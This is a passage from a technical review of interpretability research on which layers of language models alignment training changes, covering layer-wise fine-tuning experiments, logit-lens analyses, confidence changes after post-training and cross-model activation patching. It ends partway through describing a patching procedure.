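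The paper also uses the logit lens, which decodes each layer's state directly into a next-token prediction. In the largest model, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed below 5 percent for the first 50 layers and then rose above 60 percent. The paper interprets this rise as the point where adaptation to the task emerges. But in the OLMo 2 models that Lombardo and colleagues studied, the logit lens missed most of the earlier progress toward the prediction, so the late rise may reflect the coordinates of the unembedding more than the effects of SFT.

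### Large changes and useful changes

The paper tested whether the size of a layer's change indicates its importance, in which case the top layers would be the best ones to train. It divided each OLMo 2 model into five equal segments and added LoRA only to chosen segments, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. The scores below are accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

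| Model | Best placement (relative depth) | Score | LoRA at all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.2 to 0.4 | 37.5% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.2 to 0.8 | 30% | 27% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.2 to 0.6 | 32% | 29% |

The paper describes the best segment of the 7B model as "upper-middle", but its notation counts from the input, which makes this segment the second of five. Training only the top segment of the 1B model gave 13.5 percent, compared with 19 percent for all layers. Training only the bottom segment also did badly, giving 22 percent in the 13B model and 25 percent in the 32B model.

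A finer division of the 13B model, into ten segments, showed the same pattern on a different task. Accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic statements, rose from 0.450 for the first segment to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.382 for the last.

So the layers that change most when all layers are trained are a poor choice when only some are trained. One plausible reason is that few layers come after a change near the output, so it can affect how the model expresses a result but has little effect on how the model reaches it. The benefit of training middle layers also fits the finding by Nepal and colleagues that Llama's performance on mathematics drops most when certain middle layers are deleted.

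The gains are less certain than the table suggests, because the best of several placements will tend to look better than it is and because, with a fixed budget, training fewer layers allows a higher rank in each. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary SFT makes its useful changes in the middle layers, since training only those layers has to produce a different solution. Ruscio and Thompson similarly distinguish between the types of matrix where training places its updates and the types that could carry them. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) applies the restriction to preference learning by confining DPO to the lower, middle or upper third of the layers.

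### Giving every layer the same update size

Layers near the output may change more simply because the training signal starts at the output and passes backward through the network, giving late layers larger updates. Billa tested this explanation across 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, including transformers, a recurrent network and a state-space model.

Each run compares the model's states before and after fine-tuning at seven relative depths, using 290 short test inputs. A straight line fitted to the seven Procrustes distances has a positive slope if the change grows toward the output. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 standard runs. In OPT models whose fine-tuning simply continued text prediction, it stayed between 0.18 and 0.22 from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

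The control rescales the update to each layer after every step of the optimiser. If the optimiser proposes an update $\Delta W_\ell$, the layer instead receives

$$\tau\,\frac{\|W_\ell\|}{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}\,\Delta W_\ell, \qquad \tau = 0.001 .$$

Every layer thus moves by 0.1 percent of its own size, in the direction the optimiser chose. If late layers changed more only because they received larger updates, the slope should vanish. For models trained to predict text, the results were:

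| Model | Block type | Standard slope | Slope with equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125M | sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

In a parallel block, the MLP reads the same state as attention, rather than the state after attention has updated it. Block type seemed to matter among the small models, since the slope grew in GPT-2, which uses sequential blocks, and disappeared in Pythia, which uses parallel ones. The pattern reversed at 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, so block type can't be a general explanation.

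The slope also depended on the training objective. Under SimCSE, which trains a model to give different sentences clearly different vectors, the slope fell from 0.849 to −0.006 in GPT-2 and turned negative in the other three small text-predicting models. Billa suggests that this objective sends almost no signal to the early layers, and that the control then enlarges what is mostly noise.

A single slope hides much of what happened. These are the Procrustes distances behind the clearest pair:

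| Relative depth | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, standard | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2, equal updates | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.07 |
| Pythia-160M, standard | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-160M, equal updates | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

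In Pythia, the change peaked at a relative depth of 0.4 and was smaller toward both ends, so its slope of zero does not mean that all depths changed equally. In GPT-2, removing the last point would reduce the surviving slope from 0.605 to about 0.11. In the standard GPT-2 run, the last point accounts for 62 percent of the summed change by Procrustes distance but about 98 percent by CKA.

Billa chose $\tau$ so that the total change in the control would be comparable to standard training, but in Pythia-160M the control moved the states several times as far as standard training did at most depths. Some of the new profile may therefore come from heavier training overall rather than from the changed balance between layers.

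A surviving slope also doesn't prove that late layers have a special role in learning. The control equalises weight updates, but the slope is measured in states, and small changes of equal size at every layer could add up to a difference that grows with depth. States can also move without any change to the layers beneath them. When Billa froze the lower half of BERT-base, the states at a relative depth of 0.4 still moved by 0.090, compared with 0.113 in the standard run. This movement must have entered below the frozen layers, presumably through the token embeddings.

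All 240 runs trained models on Wikipedia sentences, and none used an alignment objective such as instruction tuning or RLHF, so the results can't show what causes the late changes after SFT in OLMo 2. They do show that late changes appear in training unrelated to alignment, and that update size explains these changes in some models but not others. Showing that alignment in particular acts late would require the same control on alignment data.

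### Two audits of preference training

Two lines of work measure preference training directly and reach different conclusions about its depth, although they share several authors. Das, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *SPINAL*, place the effect of DPO in the final blocks, typically layers 21 to 30. They follow two quantities through the network. One is how far the logit lens prediction moves between neighbouring layers:

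$$L_\ell = 2\arccos\sum_i\sqrt{p_\ell(i)\,p_{\ell+1}(i)} .$$

The distance $L_\ell$ is zero if the two predictions are identical and $\pi$ if they have no token in common. The other measure is an exponent $\alpha_\ell$ for the spread of the states. Das and colleagues collect the states for a batch of prompts, order the directions by how much the states vary along them, and fit a power law to how quickly that variation falls off. They report that $\alpha_\ell$ rises and $L_\ell$ falls in the late layers of aligned models, and they interpret this as the states concentrating on fewer directions while the prediction settles.

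The localisation is partly built into the method. The summary score for each model adds up the differences in $\alpha_\ell$ and $L_\ell$ over only the last ten layers, so it would miss any larger change at layer 12. Some of the plots cover all the layers. In Llama 3.2 3B the exponent changed most in the late layers, but that comparison is between a base model and an instruction-tuned one, so it includes the effects of other training besides DPO.

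The paper also gives conflicting definitions of the exponent $\alpha$. The abstract defines it as the steepness of the fall-off, so a larger value means more concentrated states. The method section instead fits $\sigma_k \approx C k^{-1/\alpha}$, where $\sigma_k$ is the size of the $k$-th direction. Under this formula, the second direction is 50 percent of the size of the first if $\alpha$ is 1 and 71 percent if $\alpha$ is 2, so a larger value means less concentrated states. The combined score is also hard to check, because the formula gives about 0.44 for Phi-2 with the published components and stated weights, while the paper reports 0.779.

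Das and colleagues found that replacing the top layers of Phi-2 with random weights removed the signature. This would happen whether or not alignment is localised there, because random layers next to the output disrupt any model's predictions. They also found that the last ten layers received 56 to 64 percent of the gradient during DPO. An equal split across some thirty layers would give those ten about a third. Billa's control removes this sort of imbalance. Das and colleagues describe the signature as correlational and don't claim that changing the late layers alone would create or remove aligned behaviour.

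*GRAFT* reports that change peaks at layer 14, layer 20 or layers 29 to 30, depending on the architecture. *MENTIS*, a closely related paper by Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026), gives the details and reports the same peaks for four pairs of models on the same 20,439 prompts. Each pair consists of an instruction-tuned model and a version with further preference training, so the comparison leaves out the step from the base model to the instruction-tuned one, which SPINAL includes.

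Their measure, called torsion, is about how much the states turn from one layer to the next. For a given prompt, let $C_\ell$ hold the centred token vectors at layer $\ell$ as rows, and let $T$ be the number of tokens. Then

$$M_\ell=\frac{1}{T}C_\ell^\top C_{\ell+1},\qquad \text{torsion}_\ell=\left\|\frac{M_\ell-M_\ell^\top}{2}\right\|_F .$$

If a layer only stretched or shrank the states along their main directions, $M_\ell$ would be symmetric and the torsion would be zero. The peak is the layer where preference training raised the torsion most.

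| Model pair | Mean peak layer (of 32) | Standard deviation over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.6 | 0.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 30.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3 | 13.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 14.2 | 3.1 |

The peaks for OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 are consistent across prompts and fall within SPINAL's late window. Mistral's peak is also fairly consistent but lies far outside that window. Llama's average peak, layer 20, should not count as a location because the peaks vary so much across prompts. Their standard deviation is 13.4, while peaks scattered at random over 32 layers would have a standard deviation of about 9. Many prompts therefore peaked near one end of the network or the other, and layer 20 may rarely be the peak itself.

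The table also contradicts the idea that architecture sets the depth. Tülu 3 8B is Llama 3.1 8B with further training, so they have the same architecture and started from the same base weights, but their mean peaks are ten layers apart. Differences in the training recipe would explain this gap better, if the Llama average is meaningful.

The changes are also small, from 0.002 to 0.008 on a baseline of 0.97 to 0.99. In all four pairs they were larger on safe prompts than on unsafe ones, with averages of 0.0059 and 0.0042 in OLMo 2, so the peaks probably don't mark a mechanism specific to refusal. Saha and colleagues checked that comparing a model with itself gives a difference below 0.0001. That rules out rounding errors, but it doesn't measure how much two models would differ if they were trained with different random seeds.

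### Weight changes across post-trained models

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) trained a Qwen model with DPO, then repeated the training as a baseline after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs. The second model had no consistent preference to learn, yet the total weight change was 1.37 for both models. The size of an update therefore can't show that a model has learned a preference. The model trained on the original pairs may not have learned much either, since its average loss was 0.69, about where DPO starts.

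*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares how much post-training changes a model's hidden states with how much those states vary between runs. The change from SFT was distinguishable from this variation. The study could not detect a change from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but it notes that this result doesn't show how small any change is.

Training changes nearly all of a model's parameters, so identifying which ones changed does not help locate alignment. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that about 98 percent of parameters differed from the base model in every post-trained version of Qwen3-14B it examined, whether the training was SFT or reinforcement learning. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from four families and found no tensor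 that was identical in both models of a pair.

The cosine similarity between corresponding blocks averaged more than 0.99 in all eight pairs, compared with only about 0.64 for Qwen2.5-Coder, which the study treats as independently trained. A cosine of 0.99 still allows a change at right angles to the original weights of up to 14 percent of their size. The relative weight change varied widely, from 0.006 in Mistral v0.3 to 0.045 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.110 to 0.156 in the Llama 3.2 models. The study attributes the larger values to heavier RLHF, but it also found that the smallest Qwen models changed three to four times as much as the larger ones, so the small size of the Llama 3.2 models may be part of the reason.

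Any weight matrix can be written as a set of input directions, a matching set of output directions and a strength for each pair. *GRRR* (2026) reports that post-training left the strengths almost unchanged and mainly altered how the existing directions connect. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, it tended to move the weights in directions that SFT had not used, and sometimes partly reversed the SFT change.

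A small weight change can also accompany a large change in the states. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on mathematical reasoning. SFT and two variants of it produced almost the same update, with cosine similarities of at least 0.97. The DPO update was much smaller and nearly at right angles to these, yet CKA in the late layers was only about 0.45. DPO used a learning rate ten times lower and about forty times fewer examples, so the difference may not come from the objective.

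The effect on the states also depends on the training algorithm. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six preference-training algorithms in three architectures. GRPO tended to make preferences easier to decode from the states with a linear classifier, DPO often made them harder to decode, and PPO, the algorithm long used for RLHF, largely preserved the original geometry. The algorithms may therefore differ too much for preference training to have one characteristic depth.

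Ruscio and Thompson compared alignment training with further training on ordinary text, a control that most comparisons of released models lack. They trained the same Pythia-410M checkpoint for 128 steps with SFT, DPO or ordinary text prediction. In the matrices that write to the residual stream, the share of the change along the unembedding's main directions was 1.42 times the chance level in all three cases. In the query and key matrices, the changes fell disproportionately along the main directions of the layer's input under every objective, as did the changes over the last 15,000 steps of the model's original pretraining. Because these patterns also appear without alignment training, they can't by themselves identify where alignment training acted. However, the DPO run was too short to produce consistent preferences, so it can't rule out differences between fully trained models.

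## How predictions develop differently in aligned models

Comparing weights and states shows how far training moved each layer, but not how that changed the model's answers. Applying a lens to a base model and its aligned version on the same prompts can help show this. The two models' decoded predictions often differ only in the later layers. Training may have changed those layers, or it may have changed earlier ones in a way the lens can't decode until near the output, as in the four-layer toy network.

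### Middle layers that lean towards the wrong answer

Deng tracked the preference between two candidate answers through 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main test set has 278 minimal pairs of prompts, which differ only in a detail that reverses the correct answer. The detail is a changed value in 200 pairs, a negation in 48 and a permission in 30. A made-up example is "The gate is open" and "The gate is not open", with the candidates "open" and "closed".

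For each prompt $x$ and layer $\ell$, the raw logit lens gives a score $z_\ell^x$ for both candidates, $t_+$ and $t_-$. Deng takes the logit margin between them, then subtracts one prompt's margin from the other's:

$$m_x(\ell)=z_\ell^{x}(t_+)-z_\ell^{x}(t_-),\qquad \mathrm{DiD}(\ell)=m_a(\ell)-m_b(\ell).$$

DiD stands for difference in differences. If the lens favours "open" because it is a common word, that advantage appears in both margins and cancels out.

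In the middle layers, the DiD often had the opposite sign from its final value, and later layers corrected it. Deng calls this a wrong-dip and records its greatest size between 25 and 90 percent of the depth. "Wrong" means opposite to the model's final answer, which was nearly always the correct one, since every model got at least 97 percent of the pairs right.

A layer can show a wrong-dip even when its prediction is right for one of the two prompts. Suppose the margins for "open" end at 3 and −2, giving a DiD of 5, but are 1.0 and 1.4 at some middle layer, giving −0.4. At that layer, the lens ranks "open" above the other answer for both prompts, which is right for the first. It is still a wrong-dip because adding "not" has made "open" slightly more likely instead of less.

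Predictions in aligned models often change like this from layer to layer. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) followed 9,000 answers to multiple-choice questions through three instruction-tuned models. The largest group of answers was unstable across layers but ended up correct. Without base models for comparison, such a result can't show whether alignment training causes the instability.

### Instruction tuning and the wrong-dip

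Deng checked in three ways whether the dip is an artefact of the lens. One was the comparison of tuned lenses described earlier. In another, Deng transplanted the middle-layer state into a neutral prompt, as in Patchscopes, and the state pushed the model towards the wrong token. This test covered all 278 pairs in 12 models.

The last check compared the raw lens with this transplant measure in different model families. In Llama, the raw lens gave a dip of 0.72 and the transplant measure gave only 0.023, so the raw lens overstated the dip about thirtyfold. The raw lens can also rank models in the wrong order. On one set of held-out pairs, it gave the Llama-3-8B base model a larger dip than the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model (0.716 against 0.487), but the transplant measure gave Llama the smaller dip (0.049 against 0.129).

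Deng therefore used the transplant measure to compare each base model with its instruction-tuned version:

| Model | Change in dip after instruction tuning | Paired t |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +0.058 | 3.10 |
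| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

Instruction tuning clearly increased the dip in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters. The reversal in Llama is much less certain, because a t of −2.31 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after the usual correction for nine comparisons. It is safer to conclude that the increase in Qwen2.5 is not a general effect of alignment training, since neither Llama-3-8B nor Qwen3-8B shows it.

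The transplant measure doesn't show which layers training changed. The model's own later layers process the transplanted state, so a larger dip could come from a different middle state or from later layers that respond differently to the same state. Transplanting a base model's state into the aligned model would help separate these explanations.

### Weakening the last layers

If late layers correct the error, weakening them should bring it back. Deng multiplied the updates from the last 15 percent of the blocks by a factor $\alpha$, so that each of these layers computes

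$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\alpha\,u_\ell ,$$

and lowered $\alpha$ from 1 to 0. At 0 the layers write nothing. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the main pairs fell only from 98 to 95 percent, so for most pairs the right answer was already in place before the last 15 percent of the blocks.

The answers that did change came mostly from pairs with large dips. Among the third of pairs with the largest dips, 11.0 percent changed, compared with none in the third with the smallest. For another 200 pairs about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3 and 3.4 percent. In Llama-8B, they were 6.7 and 0 percent.

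Pairs with large dips might be harder, and so more likely to fail under any damage. Deng tested this with quantization, which stores all the weights at lower precision and so damages every layer a little. The failures had almost no relation to the size of the dip, which is evidence against this explanation. But removing half of the MLP channels in the middle layers also caused more failures among pairs with larger dips, in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. So a large dip doesn't show that an answer depends on the late layers in particular.

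Late correction also predates alignment training. When Deng compressed the late MLP blocks of the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the pairs that failed had an average dip of 0.99, while the others averaged 0.48. In the instruction-tuned version, the averages were 1.24 and 0.62. Both versions rely on late correction for some answers, and instruction tuning seems to have increased the amount of correction needed.

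### Perfect accuracy with a larger internal error

Deng also trained models directly on this kind of task, using small LoRA runs. Ordinary SFT, which Deng calls output-only because its loss depends only on the final answer, reached 100 percent accuracy on held-out pairs. A second version added a penalty whenever the logit lens margin pointed towards the wrong answer between 30 and 85 percent of the depth. Deng then measured the dip by transplanting states, because the penalty had trained the model on the lens readings themselves:

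| Base model | Dip before training | After ordinary SFT | After SFT with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

Ordinary SFT nearly tripled the dip in the smaller Qwen model while making its answers perfect. This can happen because the loss depends only on the final margin, and later layers can outweigh a larger error in the middle layers. The same change didn't occur in Llama, so this effect also depends on the model.

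Another run trained only the last quarter of the layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The dip measured with the raw lens barely moved, from 0.487 to 0.504. The architecture nearly guarantees this, because states in the first three quarters of the network can't change if no weights there change. Only changes between 75 and 90 percent of the depth could have altered the result.

If a base model and an aligned model have different states at layer 12 on the same input, training must have changed something at or before that layer. A difference that appears only in what a lens decodes at layer 28 could come from a change almost anywhere up to layer 28. Early differences therefore locate the change much more precisely than late ones, provided both models use the same prompt and the same lens.

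Deng also compared how training changed predictions with where it changed the weights. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B both learned to reverse a preference perfectly within 150 training steps. In Qwen the dip remained large, at 1.13, and the model settled on its answer later than before, at a relative depth of 0.64 instead of 0.52. Llama settled slightly earlier than before, at 0.41 instead of 0.44. Deng describes Qwen's change as a late patch over the old preference and Llama's as a rewrite in the middle layers. Yet in both models about half of the weight change was in the later half of the layers. The difference in how the models learned the task was therefore visible through the lens but not in the depth of the weight changes, and predictions could shift late without the weights changing mainly in late layers.

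### Confident errors after post-training

Alignment training also changes how confident models are. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They measured confidence in an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens by the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

$$\bar p=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big),$$

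and counted wrong answers with $\bar p\ge0.95$ as confident errors.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, aligned | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Share, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

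The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. Part of this increase comes from a general rise in confidence, since confident correct answers also became more common. The last two columns, calculated from the same counts, adjust for the general rise and still show a large deterioration.

The exact multiples are unreliable. For Qwen3-8B, these counts give a 35-fold rise, but the paper's breakdown by dataset gives a tenfold rise, from 92 errors to 924. The paper is also inconsistent about whether instruction tuning lowered or raised the models' accuracy. Confident errors increase in every version of the numbers.

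Chat formatting could explain some of the increase, because aligned models normally receive prompts in a special template that base models lack. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested the aligned models without it:

| Model | Base | Aligned, no chat template | Aligned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

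Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence. The ratios support this. In Llama, for example, changing the weights multiplied the errors by 6.0, and adding the template multiplied them by another 5.9. But only 90 of Llama's 619 additional errors (15 percent) appeared without the template. The share was 34 percent in Qwen and 51 percent in Mistral. The comparison is also imperfectly controlled, because the base models received an instruction and two worked examples that the aligned models without a template did not. Giving the base models the same bare prompt would have fixed this.

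The released checkpoints of Tülu 3 help show which stage of training is responsible. The base model made 63 confident errors, and the number rose to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. Answer length stayed about the same, so it can't explain the trend. The average margin between the two most likely first tokens also widened at each stage, from 1.26 to 1.47, 1.78 and 2.02.

DPO has a property that encourages this. Let $\Delta$ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The derivative of the DPO loss for that pair is

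$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)<0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a positive constant. The loss therefore always rewards a larger $\Delta$, even when the model has no knowledge that would justify one. In a test on Mistral-7B, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the preference data to 2,409 after eight. A modified loss that stops rewarding $\Delta$ above a ceiling kept them to 1,559 after eight passes.

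The loss depends only on the model's output probabilities, so an optimiser can widen the margin by changing weights at any depth. The derivative therefore doesn't imply Huang and colleagues' suggestion that the model responds by scaling up its final logits.

### What the lens adds about confident errors

To find where the overconfidence arises, Huang and colleagues applied the raw logit lens to answers with high final confidence. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the margin between the top two tokens stayed at or below 0.3 through layer 26 and then rose above 4 within three layers. They conclude that overconfidence emerges only after about 85 percent of the model's depth.

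We can infer little about training from this result, because the base model's confident errors show the same late rise. Huang and colleagues selected only answers that ended with high confidence, which almost guarantees a large final margin in either model. A token with a probability of 0.95 leads any other by at least $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx2.9$. The checkpoint comparison shows that post-training makes confident errors far more common, and the lens shows how those errors develop. Neither result shows that post-training acts in the last 15 percent of the layers. Showing that would require comparing the two models on the same questions without selecting by final confidence.

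The late rise may partly reflect the layer at which the raw lens starts to work. Many of the answers are also unusual names, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that rare tokens become decodable later than common ones in all five Pythia models it tested. The delay was similar under the logit and tuned lenses. Pythia models had no alignment training, so late answers to obscure questions are normal without it.

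Huang and colleagues report only one large difference between the base and aligned trajectories, and it is in the middle of the network. At layer 16, the aligned model's decoded predictions had entropy 2.72 standard deviations lower than the base model's, a very large gap by the usual standards. If the gap reflects the model and not the lens, training changed something in the first half of the network.

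Other lens results were nearly the same in both models. The correct token ranked first in 3.8 percent of the aligned Mistral model's confident errors and 4.1 percent of the base model's. Alignment training therefore did not cause the correct token's low rank, which is typical of confident errors in general.

### When each model settles on its prediction

Huang and colleagues also measured the commitment layer of the top token. As relative depths, the averages were:

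| Model | Final answer | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | correct | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Mistral-7B | wrong | 0.873 | 0.886 |
| Qwen3-8B | correct | 0.878 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-8B | wrong | 0.892 | 0.982 |

Huang and colleagues report that the models commit to a prediction at comparable depths before and after instruction tuning. This is true of Mistral, but in Qwen, instruction tuning delayed commitment by more than three layers, to almost the end of the network.

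*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) compares six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, from Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral, OLMo and DeepSeek. In every pair, the instruction-tuned model settled on its final prediction at a later layer than the base model did. Zhou measured this using the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\ell\,\|\,p_L)$ between the prediction at each layer and the same model's final prediction. In the later layers, this divergence was larger for the instruction-tuned models than for the base models.

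Higher final confidence could produce this gap by itself, since a vague intermediate prediction is further from a confident final one. Zhou therefore matched tokens by the confidence, entropy and top-two margin of the final prediction, and the gap remained, at 0.43 nats with the raw lens and 0.76 with tuned lenses. The instruction-tuned models also changed their top token 0.2 more times on average in the remaining layers, a measure that doesn't use the distance to the final prediction.

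To control for differences in the text, Zhou fed identical continuations to both models. These are the differences from the base model in the late layers, in nats:

| Text written by | Matched on final prediction | Aligned, with chat template | Aligned, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | no | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Aligned model | yes | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Base model | no | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Base model | yes | 0.03 | 0.01 |

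On text that the aligned model wrote, the chat template accounts for about half or more of the unmatched gap, but some of the gap remains without the template. On text that the base model wrote, the gap nearly disappears after matching, and the confidence intervals include zero. The matching was less precise there, so this isn't strong evidence of no effect. Still, the result leaves open whether aligned models' predictions settle later in general or mainly when the models process the kind of text they produce.

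The gap persists with tuned lenses, so it is less likely to come from coordinates the lens can't read. Training need not have acted on the later layers, though, because changed earlier layers could supply new information that unchanged later layers take longer to resolve.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* that post-trained models settle too early and then keep a uniformly high confidence. This interpretation conflicts with Zhou's measurements, but the measurements behind it seem compatible with them. Luo, Wang and colleagues apply a softmax across layers to the predicted token's logits, which gives each layer a share of the total, and compute the entropy of those shares. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had unusually low entropy when it was very confident. Equal logits at every layer would give equal shares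 and the highest possible entropy, so low entropy means that one or a few layers dominate, as they would if the logit rose sharply in the late layers.

### Whether uncertain answers develop differently

If a model needed more layers to settle on an answer when it lacked the relevant knowledge, its trajectory could be used to flag likely errors. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested this with tuned lenses on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. They treated wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones and tracked the probability of each model's final answer letter across layers.

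The probability rose abruptly at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, then stayed somewhat lower for the wrong ones. Wrong answers tended to settle later. The correlation between being wrong and settling later was positive in 81 of the 85 combinations of model and dataset version, but it was below 0.3 in 58 of them.

The five models included Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version. The reported correlations average 0.26 for the base model and 0.23 for the instruction-tuned one, so instruction tuning hardly changed how much later the wrong answers settled. Here the late rise cannot indicate a late effect of alignment, because right and wrong answers share it and the relation is nearly the same before and after training. The tuned lens also makes it less likely that the rise comes only from a mismatch with the unembedding's coordinates. The model may still represent the content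 of its answer earlier and convert it into a letter only later.

### Where the two models' predictions separate

Luo and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B directly with its instruction-tuned version on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. At each layer they applied the raw lens, kept only the probabilities of the answer letters, and measured how far the two models' distributions differed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

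$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q)=\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q),$$

which is the same in both directions and runs from 0 to 1 bit.

The divergence was negligible in the early layers. It stayed small throughout when the models gave the same final answer, although the instruction-tuned model ended up more confident. When their answers differed, the divergence jumped at an intermediate layer, which Luo and colleagues describe as the earliest layer at which post-training qualitatively changes the model's processing.

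The measurement can't show that alignment training acts at the layer where the divergence between the two models jumps. If neither model's state yet contains a decodable preference for a letter, the two distributions will be similar however much training has changed the states. The jump may therefore mark the layer where the choice of letter becomes readable. The groups of questions also differ by construction, since the distributions must diverge by the last layer when the models' final answers differ. It would help to find the layer where each model's own preference among the letters first appears. If the jump happens at the same layer, it is weak evidence of where training acted.

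A divergence is also a single number, so it doesn't show which tokens gained or lost. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Tracing Logit Trajectories Across Layer Depth*, keep the direction of each change. With $z_\ell$ for the decoded logits after layer $\ell$, their method follows the vector

$$\Delta z_\ell=z_\ell-z_{\ell-1}$$

and combines these vectors over a whole dataset. It then computes properties such as how much successive changes rotate. For example, a layer that raises "Sure" and one that raises "Sorry" by the same amount can move a prediction equally far, but their vectors point in different directions.

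Across six languages and five tasks, Jung and Jung found consistent patterns across layers that measures of divergence and similarity often hid. In a case study on safety classification, they examined how well the trajectories separate the classes, both visually and as input to a classifier. Such a separation shows that processing differs between kinds of text, but a base model might show it too. Isolating the effect of alignment would require computing the vectors for the base and aligned models on the same prompts and testing whether the separation is larger in the aligned model. Even then, a difference in the vectors at late layers could come from a change in an earlier layer, because the vectors are still lens readings.

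Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, examined entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence without changing the order of its predictions. They selected ten from the last MLP layer of each model and found mostly the same neurons, with similar weights, before and after post-training. They concluded that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models. However, they compared the neurons' weights but not how strongly the neurons activate, so changes in earlier layers could still alter confidence by changing those activations.

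*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a case where training seems to have acted mainly on earlier components. The study measured how strongly individual attention heads affected the output when Llama-3.1-8B retrieved a user's opinion or the answer to a question. The ten strongest late heads had almost the same average effect in the base model (0.118) and the instruction-tuned model (0.117). The ten strongest early heads averaged 0.116 in the instruction-tuned model, but the same heads averaged only 0.051 in the base model. The two models received similarly worded prompts, but only the instruction-tuned model's prompts used a chat template, which may account for some of the difference.

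## Swapping layers between base and aligned models

To find what makes two models' predictions differ, researchers can copy part of one model into the other and check whether the second model then behaves like the first. They can copy either a state, which is a layer's output on a particular prompt, or weights, which training changed. The two kinds of swap can point to different layers, even in the same pair of models.

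### Moving a state

Ordinary activation patching runs one model on two prompts and copies a state from one run into the other. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced a version that runs two models on the same prompt:

1. Run the donor model and save its state at the chosen layer.
2. Run the recipient model on the same prompt, up to the same layer.
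3. Overwrite the recipient's state with the saved one.
4. Let the recipient's remaining layers run, and measure how much the output changes.

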